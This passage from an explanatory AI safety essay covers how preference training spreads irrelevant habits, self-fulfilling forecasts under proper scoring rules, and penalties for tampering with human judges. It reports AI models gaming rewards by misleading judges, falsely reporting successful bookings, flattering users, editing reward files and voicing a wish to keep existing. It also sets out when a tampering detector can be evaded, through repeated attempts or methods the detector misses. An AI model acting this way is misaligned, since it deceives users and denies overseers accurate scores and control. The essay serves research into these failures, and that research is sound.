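3. Each comparison records which answer won but not the reason, so the data contain many pairs in which only the winner has the habit.
4. A reward model fitted to these pairs learns to give higher scores to the habit as well as to quality.
5. Training against the reward model makes the habit more common.

For their main experiment, Hahm and colleagues chose a harmless habit, using the word "AI". They trained a model on examples so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half of its answers would be good and include the word, and the rest would be poor and omit it. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1, in place of human judges, ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best and worst answers to each prompt.

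Only the winning answer contained the word in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the losing answer did in 0.12%. To check that this was not specific to the AI judge, Hahm and colleagues asked people to compare answers in the same way. With human judges, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

Given two answers with similar content, one with the word "AI" and one without, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79.4% of the time. Yet the reward model fitted to its rankings gave the higher score to the version with the word in 76.9% of such pairs. The average scores were 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it. By the formula for preferences in the first section, this lead of 0.61 corresponds to a predicted 65% chance that the judge would choose the version with the word.

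Hahm and colleagues then trained the model in two ways, once against the reward model and once directly on the comparisons. Both methods raised the proportion of answers with the word from 0.194 to 1.00. They also tried having the model write several answers and the reward model pick the best, without further training. The proportion rose from 0.20 with a single answer to 0.60 with the best of 16. The quality of the answers rose too, so a developer who checked only quality would have considered the training a success.

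Nine more troubling behaviours also became more common when the reward model picked the best answer. They included promoting a brand, claiming that one sex is superior, and expressing a wish to keep existing.

### Why an unbiased reward model doesn't help

Hahm and colleagues tested a natural remedy by using four reward models that had never seen the tilted data. All four preferred answers without the word when the content was otherwise similar, but selecting the answer each model scored highest still made the word more common.

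A result from Shapira and colleagues explains why. Although they derived it to study flattery, it holds for any habit. Suppose that a share p of a model's answers to some prompt has the habit. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the answers with the habit, and m₀ the average over the answers without it, where r is an answer's score and β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting. After ideal training:

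new share = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

The share grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, regardless of why answers with the habit score higher. Even with an unbiased reward model, which gives high scores for quality, the word becomes more common if it appears more often in better answers.

If 20% of answers have the habit and score 0.2 higher than the rest, and β is 0.1, then m₁ is about 7.4 times m₀ and the share rises to about 65%. The formula also shows why it is hard to keep a rare habit rare over many rounds. A habit found in 0.1% of answers reaches only 0.7% after one round, but about 75% after four if developers start each round from the latest model and the 0.2 lead stays the same.

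Hahm and colleagues varied the link between the habit and answer quality to check that this link caused the increase. When answers with the word were only slightly better than the rest, picking the best of 16 raised the word's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, its frequency did not rise. The effect did not require the phrase "can you". In a model that linked the word to quality on all prompts, the word's frequency rose from 45.4% to 97.2%.

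The tilted data can also affect a model that never had the link. Hahm and colleagues fitted reward models to the data from the main experiment and used them to train two ordinary models. The word's frequency rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases are much smaller, as one would expect when the better answers no longer contain the word and only the reward model favours it. They also mixed tilted pairs into a standard dataset. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, selection with the resulting reward model increased the habit about as much as the original dataset had. Their proposed detector and the existing remedies they tested were only partly successful.

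### Does the link arise naturally?

Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between habit and quality into their model and leave open whether it appears in ordinary training. There are some signs that parts of the process occur there.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes this partly to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly rewarded such metaphors. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, OpenAI found that one reward signal scored answers with these words higher than similar answers without them, and that the habit began to spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

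This resembles the last two steps of Hahm and colleagues' process, in which a reward favours an irrelevant word and training makes the word more common. The first three steps are missing. Neither account shows that the model's own answers caused the reward signal to favour creatures. The preference could have come from a general liking for playful language, for example.

There is also some evidence that quality and political leaning can be linked unintentionally. Hahm and colleagues cite work by Fulay and others in which reward models trained on data about truthfulness had a political bias. Some of a model's many habits are probably more common in its better answers, and the experiment with a weak link suggests that a small difference can matter. It is still unknown how often this happens with harmful habits.

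### Misleading, tampering or neither

Wen and colleagues' models misled their judges. The judges still wanted correct answers and reasoned about what they saw, and they would have rejected the wrong answers if they had noticed the errors. The false reports of successful bookings also misled users, since a user who learned what had happened would take back the thumbs-up.

The conversations about risky decisions come closer to tampering. A user is unsure whether to do something, the chatbot plays down the risks, and the user does it and enjoys it. The later ratings come from a person whose experience and mood the chatbot has helped to change, much like Bob after he becomes a believer. The chatbot also partly misleads the user by leaving out facts they needed.

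It is harder to say whether flattery counts as tampering. Some people may want a chatbot that agrees with them, and would still want one after thinking it over. Their thumbs-up reflects their considered view, and the mistake is using it to measure good advice. Praise may stop others from asking whether the advice is any good, which counts as tampering because it interferes with their deliberation. Both probably happened with GPT-4o, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which occurred.

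None of these models altered a recorded score. Hahm and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Denison and others in which language models edited files that defined their reward, but the actual training did not use those files.

Despite its name, alignment tampering does not interfere with the judges, their deliberation or the record of their scores. The judges pick the better answer and would stand by their choice. The mistake comes later, when training treats that choice as approval of everything in the winning answer, so even a thorough examination of the judges' deliberation would not reveal the mistake.

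## Predictors that change the outcome they are scored on

People who hear a model's forecast may act on it, and then the model has influenced the event that determines its score. So a forecast can be corrupted, even though it seems harder to corrupt than a plan because events decide whether it was right.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote a short story in 2019 about the Predict-O-Matic, a forecasting machine rewarded only for accuracy. When it forecasts that stocks will rise, people buy them, which makes them rise. The machine ends up shaping events in ways its makers did not intend.

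*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that brings about its own truth, and argues that such predictions can be at fault even though they are true. For example, a baker who expects to sell 50 loaves might bake 50 and sell them all, while another 50 customers go home with nothing. The forecast was right only because the baker used it to decide how many loaves to bake.

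*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) shows that people can make an AI look more accurate without the AI learning anything. In one experiment, 201 participants did the same choice task five times. After each round, they saw what the AI had predicted, what they had chosen and how it had turned out. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7%, about what guessing would achieve, to 59.2% because the participants adapted to the AI, whose method of predicting had not changed.

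The same thing could happen to the flood panel. Suppose the town needs to know early whether to book contractors. It asks a second model how likely the panel is to approve the embankments, and the residents hear the answer before they vote. A high forecast might convince the doubters that the matter is settled, and a low one might do the same to the supporters.

### Forecasts that stay true once people hear them

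A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after people react to it. Some social scientists doubted that anyone could reliably make such forecasts in public, since announcing a forecast changes what people do. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast exists under fairly general conditions. Simon, who was interested in election polls, showed this separately the same year. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) reviews their argument.

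For a single probability, a graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the forecast and the vertical axis is the resulting probability of the event, both from 0 to 1. People's reaction is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. If the curve has no jumps, it must somewhere meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the resulting probability.

The argument fails when the reaction to a forecast is abrupt. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic in which every possible forecast is wrong. If the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, the government imposes distancing and infections stay low. If it is 50% or less, the government does nothing and infections soar.

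Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the 1954 method requires forecasters to know how the whole system works, including how much people will believe the forecast.

### A panel that hears its own forecast

Assume that the panel votes yes or no on the embankments, and that if the model announces a probability p, the panel approves with probability

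q = 0.2 + 0.6p

A forecast is a fixed point when p = q, which happens only at p = 0.5.

The model is then scored by squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with approval counted as 1 and rejection as 0. Lower is better. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score from stating the probability it actually believes, as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. If the panel had a 50% chance of approving whatever the model announced, a forecast of 50% would have an expected error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a forecast of 0%.

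When the panel does react, the expected error is 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²:

| Forecast | True chance of approval | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only honest forecast has the worst score, and the best scores go to the two forecasts that claim certainty. The expected error has two parts, which explain why:

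expected squared error = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and the second how unpredictable the panel is. Normally the forecaster can't affect the second part, so it can score better only by being more accurate. Here, a forecast of 0% adds 0.04 to the first part but cuts the second from 0.25 to 0.16.

Forecasts of 0% and 100% have the same expected error, so the model has no scoring incentive to choose one over the other. But the town is 20% likely to build the embankments if the forecast is 0%, and 80% likely if it is 100%.

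The result depends on how strongly the panel reacts to the forecast. If q were 0.3 + 0.4p, the fixed point would still be 50%, but it would now have the best score. This is partly because the fixed point happens to be at 50%, where the panel is least predictable and a small change in the forecast hardly affects how predictable it is. With an even weaker reaction, q = 0.56 + 0.2p, the fixed point is 70%. The best-scoring forecast is then about 77%, but the actual chance of approval after that forecast is only 71%.

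### Why exaggeration usually pays

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem extends beyond squared error to every scoring rule under which honesty is strictly best when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. For each such rule, some reactions to the forecast have a single fixed point that is not the best-scoring forecast. This can happen even when a change in the forecast always changes people's reaction by a smaller amount.

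They also show that such cases are the norm. If the reaction is smooth and is drawn from a suitably varied random distribution, the chance that a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best-scoring forecast is zero.

Moving a prediction 1 point away from the truth adds only 0.0001 to the first part of the squared error. But it also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the error roughly in proportion to the size of the move. A small enough exaggeration therefore lowers the total error, unless the fixed point is at 50% or people don't react to the prediction.

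With two outcomes and squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the exaggeration works out at half the strength of the reaction. If each extra 10 points in the forecast raise the outcome's probability by at most 2 points, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to 10 points. They also simulated 948 random reactions with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it led to was 0.1, and errors above 5 to 10 points were common. The simulated reactions were linear and randomly generated, so the results don't show how real people would behave.

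Developers train language models with a different proper rule, the logarithmic one, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its penalty for false certainty has no limit, so in the flood example there is no longer an incentive to forecast 0% or 100%. The best forecasts under this rule are about 17% and 83%, which lead to approval about 30% and 70% of the time, respectively.

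For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct better scoring rules, which bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes, provided that the reaction to the forecast has a known maximum strength. But these rules penalize mistakes at some probabilities enormously more than the same mistakes at others, so a model trained this way might forecast carelessly where the penalties are small. No rule can achieve this accuracy with three or more outcomes, so the method fails if the panel can postpone its decision as well as approve or reject the plan.

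### Honest forecasts with very different results

A model that always gave honest forecasts could still have several to choose from. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. There are three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%, where readers' reactions make the probability of a run equal to the forecast. The model could honestly publish any of the three, but the bank would probably survive a forecast of 10% and fail after one of 90%.

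Under squared error, the 60% forecast scores worst of the three, while 10% and 90% tie at 0.09. If the model can also exaggerate, it scores best by forecasting a run with certainty. Readers then cause a run about 95% of the time, and the expected error falls to 0.054. So a rule that rewards only accuracy favours the forecast that is worst for the bank.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises the same concern, that a predictor could lower its loss by choosing which self-fulfilling answer to give. Proposals for removing this incentive include zero-sum competition between predictors in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), scoring forecasts only when nobody has read them, and the consequence-blind training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

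### What ordinary training rewards

These results show which forecast would score best, but training may never produce it. Suppose developers fit a model to the records of 1,000 past panels. The model's outputs cannot change those panels' verdicts, so exaggerating a forecast only increases its error, and training corrects it.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat language models as predictors of this kind. They assume that a pure predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and does not sacrifice early predictions to make later ones easier. This assumption rules out some alarming plans, such as taking over resources to forecast better next year, but not the flood example, where a single forecast influences its own score. They also warn that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, its behaviour in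 unfamiliar situations could be anything.

Developers also retrain their models, and the new data may include events that earlier forecasts influenced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on this cycle, in which developers fit a model and release it, and the release changes the data.

In the flood example, suppose the first model forecasts a 90% chance of approval. The panels that hear this approve 74% of the time, so developers fit the next model to 74%. That forecast leads to 64% approval, and the next leads to 59%. With further retraining, the forecast approaches 50%, which is the honest forecast and the one with the worst score.

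Standard gradient training works in the same direction. When the forecast is 60%, the true chance of approval is 56%. Training compares the forecast with the panel's verdicts and treats the verdicts as fixed, so on average it lowers the forecast towards 56%. A higher forecast would have scored better because it would have made the panel more predictable, but training doesn't take that effect into account. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a version of this process settles at a fixed point if it starts close enough to that point and the outcome's reaction to the forecast is weak enough there.

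The fixed point that training reaches can depend on the starting forecast. In the bank example, repeated refitting raises a forecast of 65% to 90%, but lowers a forecast of 55% to 10%. The training has no built-in bias towards a bank run, but a small difference in the early data could produce one.

### Drifting into self-fulfilling forecasts

Much of the debate about whether predictors would learn to steer outcomes took place in the comments on a post by John Maxwell (2019), *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*. Maxwell argued that they would not by default, and offered the prize for a clear account of how things could still go wrong.

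In one reply, Vanessa Kosoy describes a predictor that doesn't account for the effect of its forecasts on the outcome. In each round it announces outcome A or outcome B at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs. A happens 99% of the time when the predictor announces it, and B always happens when announced. The predictor assumes that rounds are independent and that A has a fixed probability, which it tries to learn.

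The predictor ends up announcing B every time, because announcements of B come true one percentage point more often than announcements of A. If it announces B in a share f of rounds, B happens in a share f + 0.01(1 − f), which is slightly more. The predictor then announces B at that higher rate, which makes B more frequent again. If developers refitted the model only on the latest batch of outcomes each time, a model that began by always announcing A would be announcing B half the time after about 70 batches.

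Demski described a more familiar version in the same discussion. Someone keeps asking the machine what they will do, and tends to follow the answer when they can. This makes their behaviour more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its predictions start to work as suggestions. The machine and the person together act as if the learning algorithm were searching for self-fulfilling forecasts, although it is not.

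In all these cases, ordinary training can lead to a self-fulfilling forecast. But because training has not selected the forecast for how well it scores, a strategy that looks deliberate, such as the false certainty in the flood example, is less likely.

### When training searches over forecasts

Some training methods do reward influence. Suppose the model tries a range of forecasts and developers reinforce whichever ones were followed by good scores. In the flood example, forecasts of 0% and 100% will then be reinforced most, because the method compares the scores each forecast actually received, regardless of why they were good.

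Oesterheld and colleagues identify several methods with this property. Policy gradients, a standard form of reinforcement learning, make an output more likely when a good score follows it. Another method learns to estimate the score of each possible forecast and picks the forecast with the highest estimate. Developers could also introduce the incentive by accident while tuning a training procedure that is harmless by itself. If they try many versions and keep the one whose models have the best record over a long period, they will favour versions whose models steer the outcome.

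Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, used small simulated tasks to test whether a learner would improve its results by changing its own future data. They tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and meta-learning, in which an outer process tunes the learner. Learners trained with either method sometimes changed their data in this way, and strong meta-learners also did so in a simple model of content recommendation. The behaviour did not appear when the researchers added a countermeasure. This is direct evidence that the type of training matters, although the systems were tiny and the tasks were built to expose the problem.

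Lukas Finnveden had made a similar point to Maxwell in 2019. He argued that if a predictor's loss depends on what happens after people hear its forecasts, training will select models that take their own influence into account. Maxwell answered that this sounded like reinforcement learning, which was not the design he meant. Finnveden replied that developers might think they were doing ordinary prediction when they had given the model a way to change its data.

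I think Maxwell and Finnveden were each right about a different method. Gradient training that treats outcomes as given leaves out the forecast's influence on them, as Maxwell said, even when the outcomes are new. Trial and error over forecasts includes that influence, as Finnveden said. But Finnveden expected such a search to find fixed points, and the flood example shows that it can find something worse, a forecast that scores well without being honest.

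A search also needs enough data to detect the advantage. Always forecasting 50% gives a squared error of exactly 0.25, whatever the panel decides. Always forecasting 0% gives an error of 0 in four cases out of five and 1 in the fifth. Because of this scatter, the average gain of 0.05 would reach twice its standard error only after about 250 verdicts. If the model explored only as far as 60%, the gain would be 0.002 and about 10,000 verdicts would be needed. A model that forecasts one panel a month would probably never learn to steer this way, but one that publishes thousands of forecasts a day might learn quickly.

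### A forecaster that has to forecast itself

A model could also steer outcomes without having learned to by trial and error, if it worked out that its forecast would affect the result and chose the forecast accordingly. Maxwell thought this unlikely because a machine-learning system has no special awareness of itself. It might know of a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate forecasts, but it would treat that machine like any other object. He called such a system a dualist. Making it treat the machine as itself would probably take extra code.

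He added that a model can't use its own forecast as evidence while it is still working the forecast out. If it tried to simulate itself, the simulation would have to simulate itself as well, and so on. Human analysts sometimes check how the market would react to a column before they publish it, and rewrite it so that it will still be true after the market reacts. Maxwell considers this a separate step from ordinary prediction.

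Evan Hubinger, first author on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, disagreed about the default. He argued that training tends to favour simple models, and that a predictor that had learned enough about itself would hold the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its forecasts and in its picture of the world. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and the model would then in effect identify with its own description. Maxwell replied that training data is rarely about the model, and that having a brain does not teach anyone how brains work. Hubinger answered that people still have good models of their own behaviour, even without neuroscience, and the two did not reach agreement.

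The prize went to a commenter called Bunthut, whose example avoids the endless simulation. Suppose the predictor has a crude belief about itself, that the box on the desk makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century, and the predictor works out which forecast such a box would give. A low forecast would fulfil itself, because the owner would put their effort into paper copies instead, and paper copies need paperclips. The predictor therefore expects a low forecast to be correct, and gives it. Its belief about itself was arbitrary at first and became accurate because the predictor acted on it.

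In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that self-awareness was not the central issue. A predictor may believe only that some forecasting machine is always right. If it drafts a story of the future and revises it until the machine's forecast matches the later events in the story, it will tend to arrive at a fixed point. Questioning the predictor repeatedly can have the same effect if it learns each time what it last announced and how people are responding.

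Maxwell's remark about training data is also out of date. Current language models train on a lot of text about language models, so a forecasting model built from one may know well how people respond to AI forecasts. But an honest model needs this knowledge too, because a model that ignored its influence on the panel could find the 50% forecast only by luck. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* relies on the same distinction, that a system can predict the effects of its outputs even if training did not select those outputs for their effects.

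### How far the comparison with judges goes

A model that writes flood plans and a model that forecasts the verdict can both raise their scores by changing the people who react to their output, whether or not either model has learned that it has this effect.

The reassuring argument about predictors does not apply to plans scored by judges. Ordinary prediction training can avoid rewarding influence because it compares a forecast with an outcome and treats the outcome as fixed. A judge's score provides no correct answer to compare a plan with, so developers can only make high-scoring plans more likely, and this kind of search rewards influence. If the panel scores plans during training, the rewarded plans include those that scored well by wearing down doubtful members. Even a frozen reward model can reward whatever swayed earlier judges.

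The forecasting model gains from a predictable panel and can do equally well whether the panel approves or rejects a plan. The planning model gains only from approval, so its influence always favours its own plan. The town could also keep a forecast sealed until after the vote, but the panel has to read a plan to judge it.

False forecasts are also easier to catch. An auditor could collect every case in which the model forecast 0% and find that panels approved the plan in 20% of them. The auditor would need no opinion about floods or about what the residents ought to want. This check would not catch a model that chose the 90% forecast in the bank example, because that forecast is accurate.

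The same check is useless for a plan that scored 0.9 after the doubters stopped attending. The auditor would find that the recorded score matched the panel's verdict. To discover the problem, the auditor would have to look at how the panel reached that verdict.

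## How a tampering penalty works

With a tampering penalty, an auditor examines the panel's deliberation, and the findings affect the model's score and therefore what it learns.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that, without a penalty, a model in training cannot learn which of its successful methods the developers dislike.

### The rule

The flood panel deliberates for a month and gives the plan a score J between 0 and 1, as before. A detector then examines how the residents reached that score. The detector could be an investigator who reads the model's messages and interviews anyone who stopped coming to meetings, a program that searches the logs, or a combination of the two. The model receives:

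J, if the detector finds no tampering

0, if the detector finds tampering

If the model wore down the doubters, the rule cancels the 0.9 without trying to restore the 0.6, so the detector doesn't have to work out what score the plan deserved. The rule doesn't cover misleading the residents, for example with a false map, so developers would need a separate check for that.

This exact rule is a reconstruction, but researchers have discussed similar ones. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) consider an AI that interferes with cameras, software tests or other measurements to show a success that never happened. They propose giving a human overseer many overlapping measurements of what the AI did, using a detector to look for signs of tampering, and training the AI not to tamper. The measurements only have to be reliable when the AI leaves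 them alone, because the detector deals with interference. Similarly, under the flood rule, the town picks residents whose undisturbed verdict it would accept, and the detector checks that nobody disturbed them.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) also describe penalising actions that lead to tampering, but they doubt that this would work well because it "only scales to tampering we can detect". They ask how anyone would establish that a system had influenced its users' preferences, and they expect developers to deal with the most noticeable cases and miss subtler ones.

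### Why zero is enough

No plan can score below 0, so a model that the detector catches can't do better than one that left the panel alone, however bad the honest plan was. This is true whether the residents care most about houses, farmland or cost, because the argument depends only on the lowest possible score. The detector itself may still need a theory of what people value.

A fixed deduction would be weaker. If the detector took 0.1 off for tampering, a model that wore down the doubters would still get 0.8 for proposing embankments, more than the 0.7 it would get for honestly proposing upstream storage.

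The penalty has to set the model's score for the whole task to zero. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the system accepted one bad score at the start in exchange for many good ones later. Setting only the first step to zero would make converting Bob more rewarding, because he originally scored that step −100. Setting the total to zero would also remove the later gains.

### When tampering stops paying

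Real detectors miss some tampering and raise some false alarms. Four numbers determine whether tampering still pays:

- a is the score that the model's honest work would get.
- b is the score it would get by tampering, if the detector missed it.
- d is the detection rate, the share of tampering that the detector catches.
- e is the false-alarm rate, the share of honest work that the detector wrongly flags.

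Honest work keeps its score with probability 1 − e and otherwise gets 0, so it earns (1 − e)a on average. Tampering earns (1 − d)b. Tampering therefore doesn't pay if

(1 − d)b < (1 − e)a

which is the same as

d > 1 − (1 − e)a/b

The first row below is the flood example, with upstream storage as the honest plan. The other rows assume that successful tampering gets a perfect score.

| Honest score (a) | Tampered score (b) | False-alarm rate (e) | Detection rate must exceed |
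|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.736 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.905 |

When honest work scores well, even a mediocre detector can be enough, because a model that tampers risks losing a good score. Suppose the detector in the flood example catches half of all tampering and flags 5% of honest work. Wearing down the doubters then scores 0.45 on average, and honest upstream storage scores 0.665. With β at 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the honest plan over the tampering by about 8.6. Without the penalty, it multiplied the odds of the tampering over the honest plan by 7.4.

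Kumar and colleagues thought that a penalty would depend on detecting every possible form of tampering. The break-even condition is less strict, because the detector can miss many instances of each form. But the condition has to hold for every form the model might find, including mild ones. Suppose a few flattering messages would raise a score from 0.6 to 0.65, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Sending them would raise the model's expected score after penalties unless the detector catches them more than 12% of the time. That rate is low, but a few flattering messages are also much harder to detect than a campaign against the doubters.

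### False alarms

A detector's usefulness depends on how much more likely honest work is to pass than tampered work. A detector that flags work at random is useless, however much it flags, because it reduces honest and tampered scores by the same proportion.

Most detectors rate how suspicious each case is, and developers choose the threshold above which a case counts as tampering. Suppose a lenient threshold catches 70% of tampering and flags 5% of honest work, while a strict one catches 95% and flags 40%. If b is 1, the lenient threshold removes the incentive to tamper only when honest work scores above about 0.32. The strict one removes it whenever honest work scores above about 0.08, so it deters tampering in more cases despite its many false alarms.

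The drawback is that the penalty also falls on honest work. In the table's third row, the detector flags 56% of honest work, so an honest plan worth 0.6 earns only 0.264 on average. Developers then need many more panels to tell good plans from bad ones.

False alarms can also change how an honest model behaves. Roger and colleagues worry less about wrongly giving a low reward than about rewarding tampering. In their example, a program that works but looks wrong gets a low score, which encourages the AI to write programs that both work and look right. With a panel, false alarms could instead discourage the model from explaining its plans. Suppose upstream storage scores 0.7 if the model explains it fully, but that much conversation sets off a false alarm 20% of the time. If the model says very little, the plan scores 0.6 and the false-alarm rate is 2%. Explaining fully earns 0.56 on average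 and saying little earns 0.588, so training would favour the model that leaves the residents less informed.

### Hard tasks

The rule is weakest where honest work scores low, because the model loses little if it is caught. At an honest score of 0.1, the detector has to catch more than 90.5% of tampering, and at a score of 0 it has to catch all of it.

The same detector can therefore deter tampering on one task but not on another. Suppose it catches 80% of tampering and flags 5% of honest work, and successful tampering scores 1. Tampering then has a higher expected score than honest work on every task where honest work would score less than about 0.21 if not flagged.

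The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical AI safety research, raises a similar concern about physical sensors in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* If corrupting the sensors is easier than achieving the goal, developers who select for good readings may end up with powerful systems that find creative ways to corrupt the sensors. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, which used cut-off passages, shows how a hard task can have a similar effect, although their models misled judges rather than tampering with them.

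Early in training, a model may also be bad at most tasks and earn little reward without tampering. Developers could start with tasks on which it already scores well and add harder ones as it improves. This would help only with tasks that the model can eventually learn.

### Many attempts

The break-even condition compares average scores, but developers often have a model make many attempts and keep the best one. In that case, the average matters less than whether a single act of tampering succeeds undetected.

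If a detector has a 99% chance of catching each of 100 independent acts of tampering, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of catching them all, and so about a 63% chance of missing at least one. To bring the chance of a miss below 5%, it would need about a 99.95% chance of catching each act.

Searches of this size are ordinary. Uesato and colleagues had a model write 96 solutions to each school maths problem. In one version of their training, they trained the model on whichever solution a reward model scored highest. Tampering was not an issue in their experiment, but the same procedure would be risky with a panel.

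Suppose one attempt in ten involves tampering, and tampering beats every honest attempt if the detector misses it. With 96 attempts and a detector that catches 95% of tampering, the winning attempt involves tampering about 38% of the time. Training on the winners would raise the share of tampering from 10% to 38% in one round, even though 95% is far above most detection rates in the table. If the detector catches 99%, the share falls slightly, to about 9%. As a rough rule, rare tampering spreads when the number of attempts multiplied by the detector's miss rate is greater than 1.

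If developers cancelled the whole batch after a single alarm, a false-alarm rate of 5% would make them cancel 99.3% of batches of 96 honest attempts.

These figures assume that the detector's misses are independent, which they probably aren't. A detector that misses one private message will tend to miss similar ones. In the extreme case, it always catches 99% of the possible methods and never catches the rest. A model that tries enough different methods will then find one that the detector misses, and training will reinforce it. The d in the break-even condition should therefore be the detection rate for the methods that the model finds, which may be much lower than the rate for the methods that developers thought to test.

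### Scores below zero

Zero works as a penalty only if it is the lowest possible score, and reward models often use a scale with no lower limit. If an honest answer scores −2, giving a tampered one 0 rewards the tampering even when the detector catches it. Developers could convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, or set the penalty below any score honest work might get.

A penalty below the panel's scale also makes tampering riskier. If the penalty is L, tampering doesn't pay when

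d > (b − a + e(a − L)) / (b − L)

For the hard task with an honest score of 0.1, lowering L from 0 to −1 reduces the required detection rate from 0.905 to 0.48, and lowering it to −9 reduces the rate to 0.14. The required rate never falls below the false-alarm rate, however harsh the penalty.

But false alarms penalize honest work too. With a penalty of −9 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, honest work on this task earns an average of −0.36. If the model can decline the task and receive 0, declining scores better than trying. A harsh penalty is therefore practical only when false alarms are rare or the model can't avoid the task.

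### Scores relative to other answers

Some training methods compare each answer's score with the average for a batch of answers to the same prompt. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it become less likely. Subtracting the average doesn't change how the answers rank. But if every answer in a batch involved tampering and the detector caught them all, they would all score 0. None would be below the average, so the penalty would have no effect on the model. Adding an honest answer that scores above 0 to each batch would put the tampering answers below the average.

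If judges only pick the better of two answers, there is no score to set to zero. Developers could instead count a flagged answer as the loser, and discard the pair if the detector flags both. Suppose that judges always prefer a tampered answer to an honest one. The tampered answer then wins whenever the detector misses it, with probability 1 − d. The honest one wins if the detector catches the tampering and doesn't also raise a false alarm, with probability d(1 − e). Honest answers win more often if

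d > 1 / (2 − e)

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector has to catch just over 51% of tampering, whether the task is hard or easy. A comparison records narrow and wide wins the same way, so a low honest score no longer makes tampering more attractive. But developers lose information about how much better one plan is than another. Keeping only the best of many attempts would still favour tampering that the detector missed.

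### When someone else tampers

A construction firm that wants to build the embankments might pay residents to stay away from meetings. The panel's score would then be unreliable, but the model would have done nothing wrong.

The simplest rule gives the model a score of 0 whenever tampering is detected, so the detector doesn't have to identify who did it. But this rule allows sabotage. A firm that opposed a plan for upstream storage could tamper clumsily in the plan's favour, so that the detector detects it and the plan scores 0.

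The penalty also gives the model a reason to control who can reach the residents. Suppose outsiders tamper with one panel in ten and the detector always notices. Honest upstream storage then earns 0.63 on average instead of 0.7. The model could prevent this tampering by keeping visitors, journalists and independent engineers away from the panel. The residents would then understand the river less well and might give the plan only 0.65, but that is still more than 0.63, so training would favour isolating them.

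Some protection from manipulation is desirable. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, Christiano, Xu and Cotra (2021) want AI to help defend people's deliberation against outside manipulators. They imagine someone who sees a ten-second advert, carefully chosen by a marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later the person decides that paperclips are wonderful, and nothing in their deliberation looks wrong. The report warns that an AI might do harm while trying to "protect" people from manipulation, but suggests that it might reasonably isolate people from some changes if it was unsure whether unfamiliar conditions would upset their thinking.

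Courts face a similar choice when they consider whether to isolate a jury from the public. The judge decides, because either side might use isolation to its own advantage. The town itself could likewise set the rules for visitors and treat any attempt by the model to tighten them as possible tampering.

The alternative is to give the model 0 only for its own tampering, and to discard the score and convene a new panel if an outsider was responsible. This removes most of the reason to isolate residents, but the detector now has to identify who tampered. A model could encourage the firm to tamper on its behalf, so the rule would have to cover tampering that the model arranged.

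It can be difficult to establish who is responsible for tampering. One idea from Roger and colleagues is to look for situations in which evidence of tampering could easily have appeared. They point out that this would not distinguish successful tampering from a case in which the AI protected the measurements against someone else, because evidence could easily have appeared in both. They think outside tampering is irrelevant in most scenarios, which is plausible for a power plant's electricity meters but less so for a public decision in which firms and landowners have money at stake.

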